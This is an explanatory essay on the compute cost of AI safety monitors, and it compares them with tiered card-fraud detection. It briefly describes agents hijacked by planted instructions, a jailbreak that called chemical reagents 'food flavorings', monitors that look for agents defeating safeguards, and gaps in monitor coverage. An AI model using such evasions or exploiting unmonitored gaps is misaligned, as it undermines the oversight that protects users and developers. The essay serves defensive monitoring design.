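# How Much Inference Compute Deployers Should Spend on Safety Monitoring

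## What safety monitoring is and how a card payment is checked

Safety monitoring is the automated checking of what an AI model reads, writes and does, with the aim of catching harm early enough to act on it. A monitor is any such check. It may read the user's request, the model's answer, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, or the activity inside the model as it works. All of this takes computing power that could otherwise serve customers or research, and published figures for the cost lie far apart. The AI company Anthropic puts it at about 1% extra compute for its 2026 classifiers against weapons-related misuse, in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*; OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, puts it at roughly 20% for its riskiest research workloads, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). How much a deployer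 ought to spend is an open question. (A deployer is whoever runs a model for use: a laboratory serving customers or its own staff, or a firm that builds on another company's model.)

Both percentages are a monitoring overhead, the compute used for monitoring divided by the compute used for the monitored traffic. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% into a share of the company's total compute. Anthropic's 1% assumes the traffic of one large model, Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifiers would add a higher percentage to the compute of a smaller model.

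### Inference compute and the 2N rule

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, not to train it. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's 1% figure, applies this rule to a model with 4 billion parameters and gets about 8 billion operations per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.

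The 2N rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Cunningham and colleagues cite for the rule, includes this work as a second term that grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, this term equals 2N when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model holds for each token. At a width of 4,096, that is around 49,000 tokens. Most chats stay well below this length. A long session by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by calling software tools) can exceed it, and 2N then understates the compute needed to read the whole session.

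Because the 2 in the rule cancels, a monitor that reads every token once has an overhead of roughly its parameter count divided by that of the model it watches. A 4-billion-parameter monitor on a 200-billion-parameter model has an overhead of 2%.

That kind of monitor is called an external classifier. It is a separate, usually smaller model trained to label an exchange as harmful or harmless. A model-based reviewer is a general language model that receives a transcript and instructions to judge it. It tends to be larger than an external classifier, and if it reasons in writing before reaching a verdict, each token of that reasoning requires another 2N operations. An activation probe uses far less compute than either because it is a very small classifier that reads internal activity the watched model has already computed, so no second model has to run.

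Deployers often chain monitors into a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. The share it passes on is the escalation rate. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter classifier above escalates 5% of traffic to a reviewer with 100 billion parameters. Running the reviewer on all traffic would take 50% as much compute as the model being monitored, but running it on only the escalated cases takes 2.5%. Including the classifier, the total is 4.5%. In a month-long trial of Anthropic's system on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the first stage escalated about 5.5%.

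### What monitors look for, and when

Some monitors look for misuse by users. Anthropic's classifiers screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which often use a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). Other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's monitors search the tool actions and available reasoning of its research models for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. For publicly released models, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists both misuse and misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) as risks to protect against.

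Some cases fit neither description. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) study agents that read instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or an email, and then follow them. The user has done nothing wrong, and the model is following instructions, though they are the attacker's and not the user's. A monitor that reads only the user's prompts will miss this.

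The more text a monitor has to read, the more compute it uses. One exchange may be enough to reveal a request for weapons help, but the monitor may need to read the question along with the answer. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless if the monitor reads only the answer. An agent's misbehaviour may become clear only over a long run of tool calls, and then the monitor has to read the whole run.

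Monitors also differ in when they act. A monitor that blocks in real time stops the harm before it is complete. Anthropic's classifiers score an answer in batches of tokens while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe against an outside team's successful attacks. Most detections came before the answer began. Monitoring reduced the number of harmful behaviours with at least one successful, unflagged attack from 77 to 16, out of 88 tested.

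The alternative is to review afterwards. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that read each session after it ended and sent suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Later review can be slow and thorough without keeping a user waiting. But it comes too late to prevent an action, and Abbasi and colleagues say that a catch in their own after-the-fact audit only identifies a hijacked session.

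OpenAI's August 2026 system falls between the two. Its probes run at every token, but the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. Half an hour is fast for a human response, but an agent can take many actions in that time.

Who a mistaken flag affects depends on what the monitor does next. If it blocks the request, an innocent user doesn't get an answer or has their work interrupted. If it only refers the case for review, the user notices nothing and a reviewer loses a few minutes.

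### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), instead report the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to catch. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. It is a property of the traffic rather than the monitor, but it strongly affects how likely a flagged case is to be harmful.

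In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks a million sessions with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be a respectable result.

| Base rate | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
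| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The monitor is identical in every row. What changes is that the harmful sessions run out while the harmless ones do not, so the pile of mistaken flags stays near 10,000 as the pile of correct ones shrinks. The last column, which statisticians call precision, is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

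The formula implies that when harm is rare, most flags are false if the false positive rate exceeds roughly the base rate times the recall. If a harm occurs in one session in 100,000, even a monitor that catches every case needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half its flags to be right.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language model developers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, not the ability to recognize attacks, limits a system that watches a network for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common attacks are and taking "90% accurate" to mean that 90% of alarms are real.

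Tests of AI monitors can encourage the same mistake because harm is common in the test data. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited. They also calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were under attack. Given one attacked session and one harmless one, the detector ranked the attacked session as more suspicious about 88% of the time, a decent result on the usual summary score. At the 2% rate, though, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. This detector is much weaker than the one in the table, with a false positive rate about a quarter of its recall, so the result doesn't show how monitors perform in general. But 2% is probably higher than the real rate of successful attacks, and a lower rate would mean more false alerts for each true one.

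*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee another model's misconduct, uses a base rate of 8%. This is the rate of malicious requests by users, used because no better figure was available. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than a quarter of cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. At the 8% base rate, a monitor with 75% recall meets that standard if its false positive rate is no higher than about 2.8%. If the true base rate were 0.1%, the same monitor would need a false positive rate no higher than about 0.03%.

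Nobody knows the true base rates well, because a deployer can count only the harm it finds. The available evidence suggests that serious cases are very rare. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's review of tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Anthropic's deployed classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one query in 2,000. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with weapons (an invented figure), at most one flag in 50 could be correct, even if the classifiers caught every attempt.

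False positive rates per exchange and per session also cannot be compared directly. If errors were independent, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange would have nearly a 10% chance of raising at least one false flag in a session of 200 exchanges. The errors are not quite independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags one passage will probably wrongly flag similar ones.

A weak flag is still useful because it leaves fewer sessions for a second monitor to check. In the 0.1% row, the monitor flags 10,890 of a million sessions, and harm is about eighty times as common among these as in the full set. Suppose a second monitor, equally good and with errors unrelated to the first one's, checks only the flagged sessions. It keeps 810 of the 900 harmful sessions and about 100 of the harmless ones, so 89% of what remains is harmful, though recall falls from 90% to 81%. In practice,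 it is hard to find monitors whose errors are unrelated. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, which is a reason to combine different kinds of monitor.

The share of harmful sessions a deployer catches depends on both recall and coverage, which is the share of its traffic that any monitor sees. If monitors see only 80% of sessions in the 0.1% row, and harmful sessions are spread evenly across the traffic, they catch 720 of the 1,000 harmful sessions instead of 900. This gap doesn't show up in the monitor's own test results. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring, aimed at the workloads it thought riskiest, had not covered every training and inference run that used tools.

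### A card payment from checkout to dispute

Much the same arithmetic applies when card companies check payments. Suppose somebody orders an $80 pair of headphones online. The buyer is the cardholder, and the shop is the merchant. The merchant has a contract with an acquirer, the bank or payment company that accepts card payments on its behalf. The issuer is the bank that provided the cardholder's card. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and writes the rules.

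The merchant makes the first decision. Its fraud software, often rented from a payment company, can check the order, the device and the delivery address, and the merchant may refuse the sale before any bank is involved. Otherwise the merchant sends an authorization request to the acquirer, which forwards it to the network. The network then routes it to the issuer, sometimes with a risk score attached.

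The issuer makes the main decision. It checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, makes its own estimate of the chance of fraud, and then approves or declines the payment, normally within a second or two of the buyer pressing the button. For some online purchases, the issuer first asks the buyer to prove who they are, for instance with a code or in a banking app. If the issuer's systems are down, the network can approve or decline the payment in its place, following limits the issuer set.

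The merchant does not have to ship an order just because the payment was approved. If the order looks odd, an employee can hold it and review it, and there is time to do this because the headphones have to be packed before they ship. The money moves later, usually within a few days, from the issuer through the network's settlement system to the acquirer and then to the merchant, less fees.

Weeks later, the cardholder may see the $80 on a statement and not recognize it. They complain to the issuer, which decides whether the complaint is valid under the network's rules. If it is, the issuer reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence such as a delivery record. If the two sides still disagree, the network rules on the case. The merchant usually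 bears the loss from online fraud, but if the issuer had verified the buyer, the issuer usually bears it.

The issuer can also wrongly refuse a real customer, which the industry calls a false decline. A safety monitor makes the same kind of error when it blocks a harmless request. The industry measures fraud losses in basis points, each of which is one hundredth of one percent. A firm that loses 10 cents to fraud on every $100 of payments is losing 10 basis points.

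Card payment checks are a useful comparison for AI monitoring because both fields look for a rare harm in enormous volumes of activity, and neither could afford to have people review everything. Both use cheap automated checks first and scarce human reviewers last. Software checks a card payment within the first second, and an employee looks at it only if something seems wrong. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the same order for AI agents, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, two further layers of automated investigation, and finally human responders. Payment firms have spent decades deciding how much traffic each layer should pass to the next and how much fraud to tolerate, and they have tracked what it cost them.

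## How payment firms score transactions in tiers and decide which to block

### Fixed rules, then a score within a tenth of a second

The first checks on a card payment are fixed rules, which need almost no compute. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one in daily use at a payment company. The system first checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is blocked. For an online purchase, these checks take a few milliseconds. The system then applies if-then rules that investigators write by hand. The real rules are confidential, but the paper gives a realistic example: deny any internet payment made on an unsecured website. Such a rule runs quickly because it uses only data from the payment itself, not the cardholder's history. It also has to be right nearly every time, because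 it refuses the payment outright.

Merchants can add their own rules. *Fraud prevention rules*, a guide for businesses that take online payments through Stripe, includes examples such as blocking cards issued abroad and sending prepaid card payments above $1,000 to a person for review. A merchant can first run a new rule in the background to see what it would have done, then apply it to 5% of matching payments and raise the share over time.

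Handwritten rules catch only the kinds of fraud that investigators already know about, but a machine-learning model can pick up combinations of signals that nobody has written down. The model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and scores a new payment by estimating the chance that it is fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about Stripe's fraud system, gives inputs that include whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, whether it belongs to a service that hides the user's location, and how often the card was declined in the past day.

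Stripe's Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author at the European payment company Worldline, gives about the same time limit for checks made during a payment. Visa's similar product, Decision Manager, turns hundreds of data points into a score from 0 to 99 within milliseconds. Visa reports that Decision Manager resolves 98.83% of transactions automatically.

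The software has a tenth of a second to score a payment, which leaves little time to study the cardholder's spending habits. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that companies often work these out beforehand, including the cardholder's average spending, the usual number of payments in a day and the location of recent purchases. The software then only has to look them up.

Firms differ in when they score a payment. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the learned model runs after the company has authorized the payment and produces a list of alerts for investigators. According to Stripe's *AI for fraud detection*, Radar finishes its analysis within the authorization window, so it can still stop the payment.

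Stripe, which sells Radar, says that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both of these round figures are right, about half of the payments Radar blocks would be legitimate even if it caught every fraud, and more than half if it missed some.

### Extra authentication, human review and refusal

Radar sorts its scores into normal, elevated and highest risk. For payments in the middle tier, the merchant has options that cost less than wrongly blocking or allowing a payment. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a control that sends medium-risk payments through 3D Secure, in which the card issuer verifies the buyer. Most buyers don't have to do anything unless the issuer detects something unusual.

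When a card issuer verifies a payment through 3D Secure, the issuer usually bears any fraud losses, so merchants have a strong reason to request this check on doubtful payments. But the extra step makes some honest buyers abandon their purchases. Stripe warns that indiscriminate use might reduce completed sales, and one of its sample rules requests authentication only if the risk is above normal and the amount is over $25.

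By default, Stripe also marks elevated-risk payments for human review. The payment still goes to the bank, and the bank's response gives the reviewer more information, such as whether the card's security code matched. At a card company, an investigator phones the cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. If they didn't, the investigator blocks the card and checks its other recent transactions. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this work long and tedious. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and they may start ignoring alerts if too many are false.

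Payment firms refuse the payments with the highest scores. Stripe lets merchants choose a setting that maximizes protection, one that maximizes revenue, or one in between. Before switching, a merchant sees an estimate, based on the past four months, of how much fraud the new setting would block and how many payments the merchant would gain or lose. Another control blocks more of the risky payments while a merchant is under attack, then returns to the usual threshold.

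### Monitoring after the payment

Much fraud gets past the real-time checks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, firms tune these checks for precision at the expense of recall to avoid blocking genuine payments. Slower models then review completed payments with more context, and investigators verify the alerts. In the system they studied, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the others took up to a week or ten days.

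The delay costs money because thieves tend to use a stolen card several times in quick succession. But the later payments also help show whether an earlier one was fraudulent. Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of cards had at least one further transaction, and about 70% had at least three. Nguyen and colleagues tested two models on over 30 million transactions. The model that used the payments before and after a transaction caught more frauds and more compromised cards than the one that used only the transaction and earlier payments. For instance, a first purchase in a foreign country may look suspicious, but if every later purchase is in the same area, the cardholder is probably travelling.

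Late detection can't undo the first fraud, but it can prevent later ones, so its value depends on whether the offender would have done more harm. Thieves usually use a stolen card more than once, whereas an AI agent that has deleted a database may have done all its damage at once.

### The cost-based threshold

The point at which a firm should refuse a payment depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a merchant receives a $100 order for goods that cost $80, so that an honest sale earns $20. If the order is fraudulent, the $100 comes in and goes out again. The merchant has lost the $80 of goods and pays a $20 chargeback fee, which makes $100 in all. With p as the probability of fraud, the expected profit from each choice is:

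accept = 20 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

refuse = 0

Accepting is profitable on average while p is below 20/120, or 1/6. The merchant should refuse when the probability of fraud is above that, about 17%. In general:

refusal threshold = cost of a false decline ÷ (cost of a false decline + cost of a fraud)

The merchant should accept an order with a 15% probability of fraud, because such orders earn $2 on average. It should refuse an order at 18%, even though 82% of those buyers are honest. A fraud system can therefore work well even if a large share of the orders it refuses are genuine. *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection* cites analysts who put false positive rates in online shopping at 30% to 70%. Those figures are plausible only as the share of refused orders that were genuine, because no shop could survive refusing 30% of its honest customers.

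Turning away a real customer may cost more than $20. The same paper notes that many cardholders use a card less after a wrong refusal, and they may well avoid the shop too. If lost future sales raised the cost of a false decline to $60, the threshold would rise from 17% to 37.5%.

### When human review pays

Now give the merchant a reviewer who costs $3 per order and always finds the truth. The merchant then ships every honest order and refuses every fraudulent one:

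review = 20 × (1 − p) − 3

Compared with accepting every order, review saves the $100 loss on each fraud, so it is worth its $3 cost when 100 × p is more than $3, which means p is above 3%. Compared with refusing every order, review keeps the $20 profit on each honest one, so it is worth its cost when 20 × (1 − p) is more than $3, which means p is below 85%. The merchant should accept orders with a fraud probability below 3%, refuse those above 85% and review the rest. The 17% threshold applies only when there is no reviewer.

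Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer catches a share r of frauds and wrongly refuses a share f of honest orders, the formula becomes:

review = 20 × (1 − p) × (1 − f) − 100 × p × (1 − r) − 3

The table assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong about a fraudulent order and an honest one.

| Reviewer's error rate | Review pays when the fraud probability is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% and 85% |
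| 10% | 5% and 54% |
| 20% | 8% and 36% |
| 30% | 12% and 25% |
| 40% | 16% and 17% |

At an error rate of 41% the band disappears, and the merchant does better relying on the score alone. The upper limit falls faster than the lower limit rises, because a missed fraud costs five times as much as a lost sale. But the change in the lower limit probably affects the reviewers' workload more. Fraud is rare, so far more orders have a fraud probability of 3% to 8% than of 36% to 85%.

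The $3 cost also applies only if another reviewer is always free. If the queue is full, reviewing one order means dropping another, and the cost is whatever the dropped review would have saved. If that is $10, even a perfect reviewer is worth using only when the chance of fraud is between 10% and 50%.

### Why thresholds depend on the amount

The calculation changes with the size of the order. The next table uses the same 20% margin, $20 chargeback fee and perfect $3 review.

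| Order | Without review, refuse above | Review pays between |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7% | never |
| $20 | 10% | 8% and 25% |
| $100 | 17% | 3% and 85% |
| $1,000 | 20% | 0.4% and 98.5% |

The refusal threshold changes only moderately with order size, because the profit and the loss both grow with the order. It is lower for small orders because the fixed chargeback fee is large relative to the profit. The review band changes much more, because checking a $1,000 order costs no more than checking a $20 one.

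Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derive the issuer's version of the threshold in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*. They assume that acting on a suspicious payment costs a fixed amount, mainly for investigating it and contacting the cardholder, whether or not it is fraud, and that missing a fraud costs the full amount of the payment. The threshold is then the cost of acting divided by the payment amount, which is how the 3% limit arose above ($3 ÷ $100). In their example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it has an expected loss of €100, and acting on it costs about €10, so the issuer should act even though the payment is probably genuine. At that cost, the threshold is 1% for a €1,000 payment and 10% for a €100 one, and a payment under €10 is never worth checking. The formula leaves out the annoyance to the customer,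 though Höppner and colleagues say that a firm could add a cost for it.

Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues tested this kind of rule in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, using card payments from the last two months of 2012. The test set had 125,000 payments, including about 600 frauds worth €148,562 in total, and they assumed that each investigation cost €2.50. Using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with the single threshold that minimized cost, they reduced the combined cost of missed fraud and investigations to €45,504. When they instead weighed each payment's amount against the €2.50, the cost fell by another €8,870. Recall, the share of frauds caught, was almost 25% lower, but the model caught the expensive ones. They also tried setting the cost of every missed fraud at 100 times that of an investigation, and every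 model they tested this way did worse.

These rules need true probabilities, so a score that only ranks payments by suspicion is not enough. Because fraud is so rare, developers often remove most of the genuine payments from the training sample, which makes the model overestimate risk. If half the training sample is fraud but the real rate is 0.5%, a payment that the model rates at 50% has only about a 0.5% chance of being fraud. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues trained on such a balanced sample, and their random forest performed very badly under the amount-based rule until they corrected for the overestimate.

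### Value detection rate and precision among the top alerts

When a firm can inspect only a fixed share of payments, it has to rank them. Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), in *Value Detection Rate*, a paper from the bank JP Morgan, define a measure that the industry uses for this:

value detection rate = value of the fraudulent payments inspected ÷ value of all fraudulent payments

The value detection rate is the share of the total dollar value of fraud that a firm catches. If there are nine frauds of $20 and one of $820, a firm that catches only the large one has a value detection rate of 82% but a recall of 10%, because it caught one fraud in ten. Inspecting every transaction would give a value detection rate of 100%, so the measure is useful only with a limit on the share of transactions inspected.

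To raise this rate, the firm multiplies each payment's fraud probability by its amount and inspects the payments with the highest results. It would inspect a $2,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud before a $50 payment with a 60% chance, because the expected losses are $100 and $30. Dervovic and colleagues compared this ranking with ranking by probability alone on two public data sets. Ranking by expected loss captured more fraudulent money over a wide range of inspection limits, as expected, since it was designed to do so.

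The amount of one payment can understate the potential loss. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), a firm that looks only at transaction value may well overlook the early frauds on a stolen card. Dervovic and colleagues themselves mention thieves who try several small payments before a large one. Catching a $2 test purchase may prevent a later $800 fraud, and a better ranking would count that $800.

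Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also object that weighting by amount can produce many false alerts when investigators need precise ones. They prefer to measure precision among the top alerts. If investigators can check 100 cards a day, precision is the share of the 100 most suspicious cards that are compromised. They count cards rather than payments because an investigator who phones a cardholder checks all the recent payments. If 40 of the 100 cards are compromised, precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were compromised that day, the highest possible precision was 50%, so the system achieved 80% of the maximum.

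I would not treat these as rival answers to the same question.

Precision among the top alerts measures how well a firm uses its investigators' time, and value detection rate measures how much money they save. A firm that tracks only value detection rate may wear out its investigators with false alarms. Ranking by value is harder for AI deployers because requests have no monetary amount attached. They would have to estimate the possible harm, perhaps by category.

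### Late and missing labels

All these calculations depend on knowing which past payments were fraudulent, and firms learn this slowly because disputes arrive weeks after the payment. Manapat gives the example of a firm that builds a model at the end of December, trains it on payments up to the end of September and tests it on October's. The firm leaves out the last 60 days to give disputes time to arrive, so even the newest payments in the test are two months old when the model goes into use.

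Investigators provide labels much sooner, but only for the few payments they check, which are those that already looked most suspicious. Any other payment counts as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data as a normal payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their scores. They report that this was effective in experiments on more than 75 million transactions.

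Refused payments are a harder problem because the firm never learns whether they were fraudulent. It can't measure how many honest customers it turned away or use the refused payments to train the next model. Manapat describes a new model that was built a year later by the same method and performed much worse. He says the main reason was that the old model had been blocking payments all year, so the new one was trained on data with much of the fraud already removed. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour somewhat.

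His remedy is to let a small random share of the suspicious payments through and see what happens. Suppose a system handles a million payments and would normally block 100,000 of them. It lets 5% of those through, which is 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each stands for 20 similar payments, so the full 100,000 contained about 80,000 frauds, and the system's precision is 80%. If another 10,000 frauds were among the payments it approved, its recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. (The numbers are invented, and real fraud is much rarer.)

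Manapat recommends letting more payments through near the blocking threshold and very few at the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or fewer. Letting the same share through at every score wastes money, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraud and the firm learns little from it. The firm then weights each result by the inverse of the payment's chance of being let through, so a payment with a one-in-100 chance counts as 100 payments. A risk team might set a budget for the losses it accepts this way, such as $10,000 a month. A larger budget gives more accurate estimates.

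An AI deployer could hardly answer a suspected request for weapons help to find out what the user would do with the answer. But a person can read the request without the model answering it. Checking a random sample of requests this way takes up reviewers' time instead of causing losses.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies a system that approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to people. The system may automate a decision only if random audits of past cases show that its error rate is acceptable. These audits take reviewers' time immediately, but their results arrive only after the labels do. Running too few audits delays automation, while running too many makes auditing most of the work.

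Deng simulated this on three public data sets, assuming that fraud had not changed since the audits. On one of them, the system automated 84.4% of decisions and left the other 15.6% to reviewers. The reviewers also audited automated decisions equal to 8.5% of all cases, which brought their workload to 24.1%. On a cryptocurrency data set, audits made up more than half of the reviewers' work.

Assuming that fraud stays the same is optimistic. Deng proves that past audits alone, however many, cannot guarantee today's error rate, because the newest cases have no labels yet and could all be different. A firm has to assume some limit on how fast fraud changes, and Deng's method requires the firm to set that limit before anyone looks at the audit results.

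## What payment firms spend on fraud control and how much loss they accept

### Fraud losses in basis points

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, when people paid or withdrew $51.92 trillion with cards, according to *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide 2024* (2025) by the Nilson Report, a card industry newsletter. The loss rate was therefore 6.4 basis points, down from 6.8 in 2022 (Nilson Report, *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023*). The United States had 26% of the volume but 42% of the losses (Mammoth Times, *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion*, 2026), which works out at about 10 basis points in the United States and 5 elsewhere.

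The fraud rate is higher on American debit cards. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) surveys banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Fraud on their debit and prepaid cards came to 17.6 basis points in 2023, up from 7.8 in 2011. About one transaction in 930 was fraudulent, close to Stripe's rate, and the average loss was $78. The Federal Reserve's basis-point figure is not strictly comparable with Nilson's, because Nilson includes cash withdrawals in its volume and the Federal Reserve does not.

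The lowest figure comes from Europe. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) put fraud at about 0.002% of payment value in 2024, or 0.2 basis points. That figure covers bank transfers as well as cards, and large transfers between businesses add a great deal of payment value but little fraud, so it doesn't show that European cards are thirty times safer.

The fraud rate on Australian cards is much higher at overseas online merchants than at domestic ones. Domestic online fraud fell to a record low of 75 cents per $1,000 in the 2025 financial year, while the overseas rate was $10.75, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. Overseas online purchases were 3% of card spending but 52% of card fraud.

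| Payments | Year | Fraud loss (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| All payment types, Europe | 2024 | 0.2 |
| Cards, worldwide | 2024 | 6.4 |
| Australian cards, domestic online | 2025 | 7.5 |
| Cards, United States (calculated) | 2024 | 10 |
| Debit and prepaid cards, large US banks | 2023 | 17.6 |
| Australian cards, overseas online | 2025 | 107.5 |

British banks also estimate how much fraud they stop. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) collects losses and case numbers from the trade body's members, including banks, card issuers and acquirers. In 2025 they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder did not approve) and failed to stop another £703 million, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026*. Thieves therefore got about 30 pence of every pound they tried to take. The prevented amount is less reliable than the loss figure, because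 a thief who tries a blocked card five times could add to it five times.

### What debit card issuers spend

The Federal Reserve's survey is unusually useful because it reports both prevention costs and fraud losses. In 2023, the issuers surveyed spent an average of 2.8 cents per transaction on fraud prevention, or 5.7 basis points of the average $48.86 transaction. They lost 2.4 cents per transaction to fraud, while all parties, including merchants and cardholders, lost a total of 8.6 cents. Issuers spent about $1.17 on prevention for each dollar they lost and 33 cents for each dollar lost by all parties.

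These ratios are somewhat too low. They include the costs of investigating fraud, answering customers' calls about it, securing data and developing new tools, but not the cost of monitoring transactions during authorization, which the Federal Reserve counts as a processing cost. Issuers spent 4.1 cents per transaction on all processing. Even if all of that went to monitoring, they would have spent only 80 cents on fraud control per dollar of total losses, so the true ratio is between 0.33 and 0.80.

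The cost of monitoring is probably near the bottom of that range. Some issuers broke down their processing costs, and the published parts, which leave out monitoring, add up to 3.6 of the 3.8 cents. That would leave 0.2 cents for monitoring. Rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from zero to 0.4 cents, but the breakdown still suggests that automated checks cost far less than the work around them.

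The ratio also varies a lot by card type. The next table separates networks that traditionally used a signature from those that used a PIN. Losses and spending are in basis points of payment value.

| Transactions | Issuers' prevention spending | Issuers' own losses | Everyone's losses | Spending per $1 of everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.7 | 5.0 | 17.6 | $0.33 |
| Debit, signature networks | 5.7 | 4.0 | 17.9 | $0.32 |
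| Debit, PIN networks | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.7 | $0.72 |
| Prepaid cards | 46 | 133 | 313 | $0.15 |

Issuers spend much more on fraud control for prepaid cards, where fraud is worst, but not in proportion to the losses. A few large programmes seem to account for most of the prepaid losses, since the median prepaid issuer lost only 4.4 basis points.

PIN debit networks have less fraud than signature networks partly because a PIN stops many thieves before monitoring is needed. In 2023, fraud on transactions where the card was physically present was 5.1 basis points on PIN networks and 14.2 on signature networks, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

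For comparison with AI, 5.7 basis points is misleadingly small because it is a share of the money that passes through the system, whereas monitoring overhead is a share of the cost of running the system. Issuers' prevention spending equaled 68% of what they spent on processing payments and made up 22% of their total costs per transaction. Much of this pays for people, so it isn't a target for AI compute, but it shows that a mature industry can spend a substantial share of its operating costs on preventing a harm that affects one transaction in 930.

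### Merchants' budgets and manual review

The main evidence on merchants' own fraud checks is an annual survey by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association for online sellers. Its *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* covers 1,278 people who manage payments or fraud at merchants in 37 countries. On average, their firms sent 21% of orders to a person for review, down from 25% in 2024. Reviewers declined 18% of those orders.

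The association's members, who are mostly large online sellers, reviewed only 8% of orders and declined 22% of those they reviewed. They screened 83% of orders by software, compared with 52% at other large merchants. This looks like a better use of reviewers, though only 52 members answered the question and the share of orders they reviewed was 3% a year earlier.

An average across firms is also a poor guide to the average order, because a small shop that checks everything by hand counts as much as a retailer with millions of orders. Visa's reported automation rate for Decision Manager would leave barely 1% of transactions for people to review, and that figure and the average across firms could both be right.

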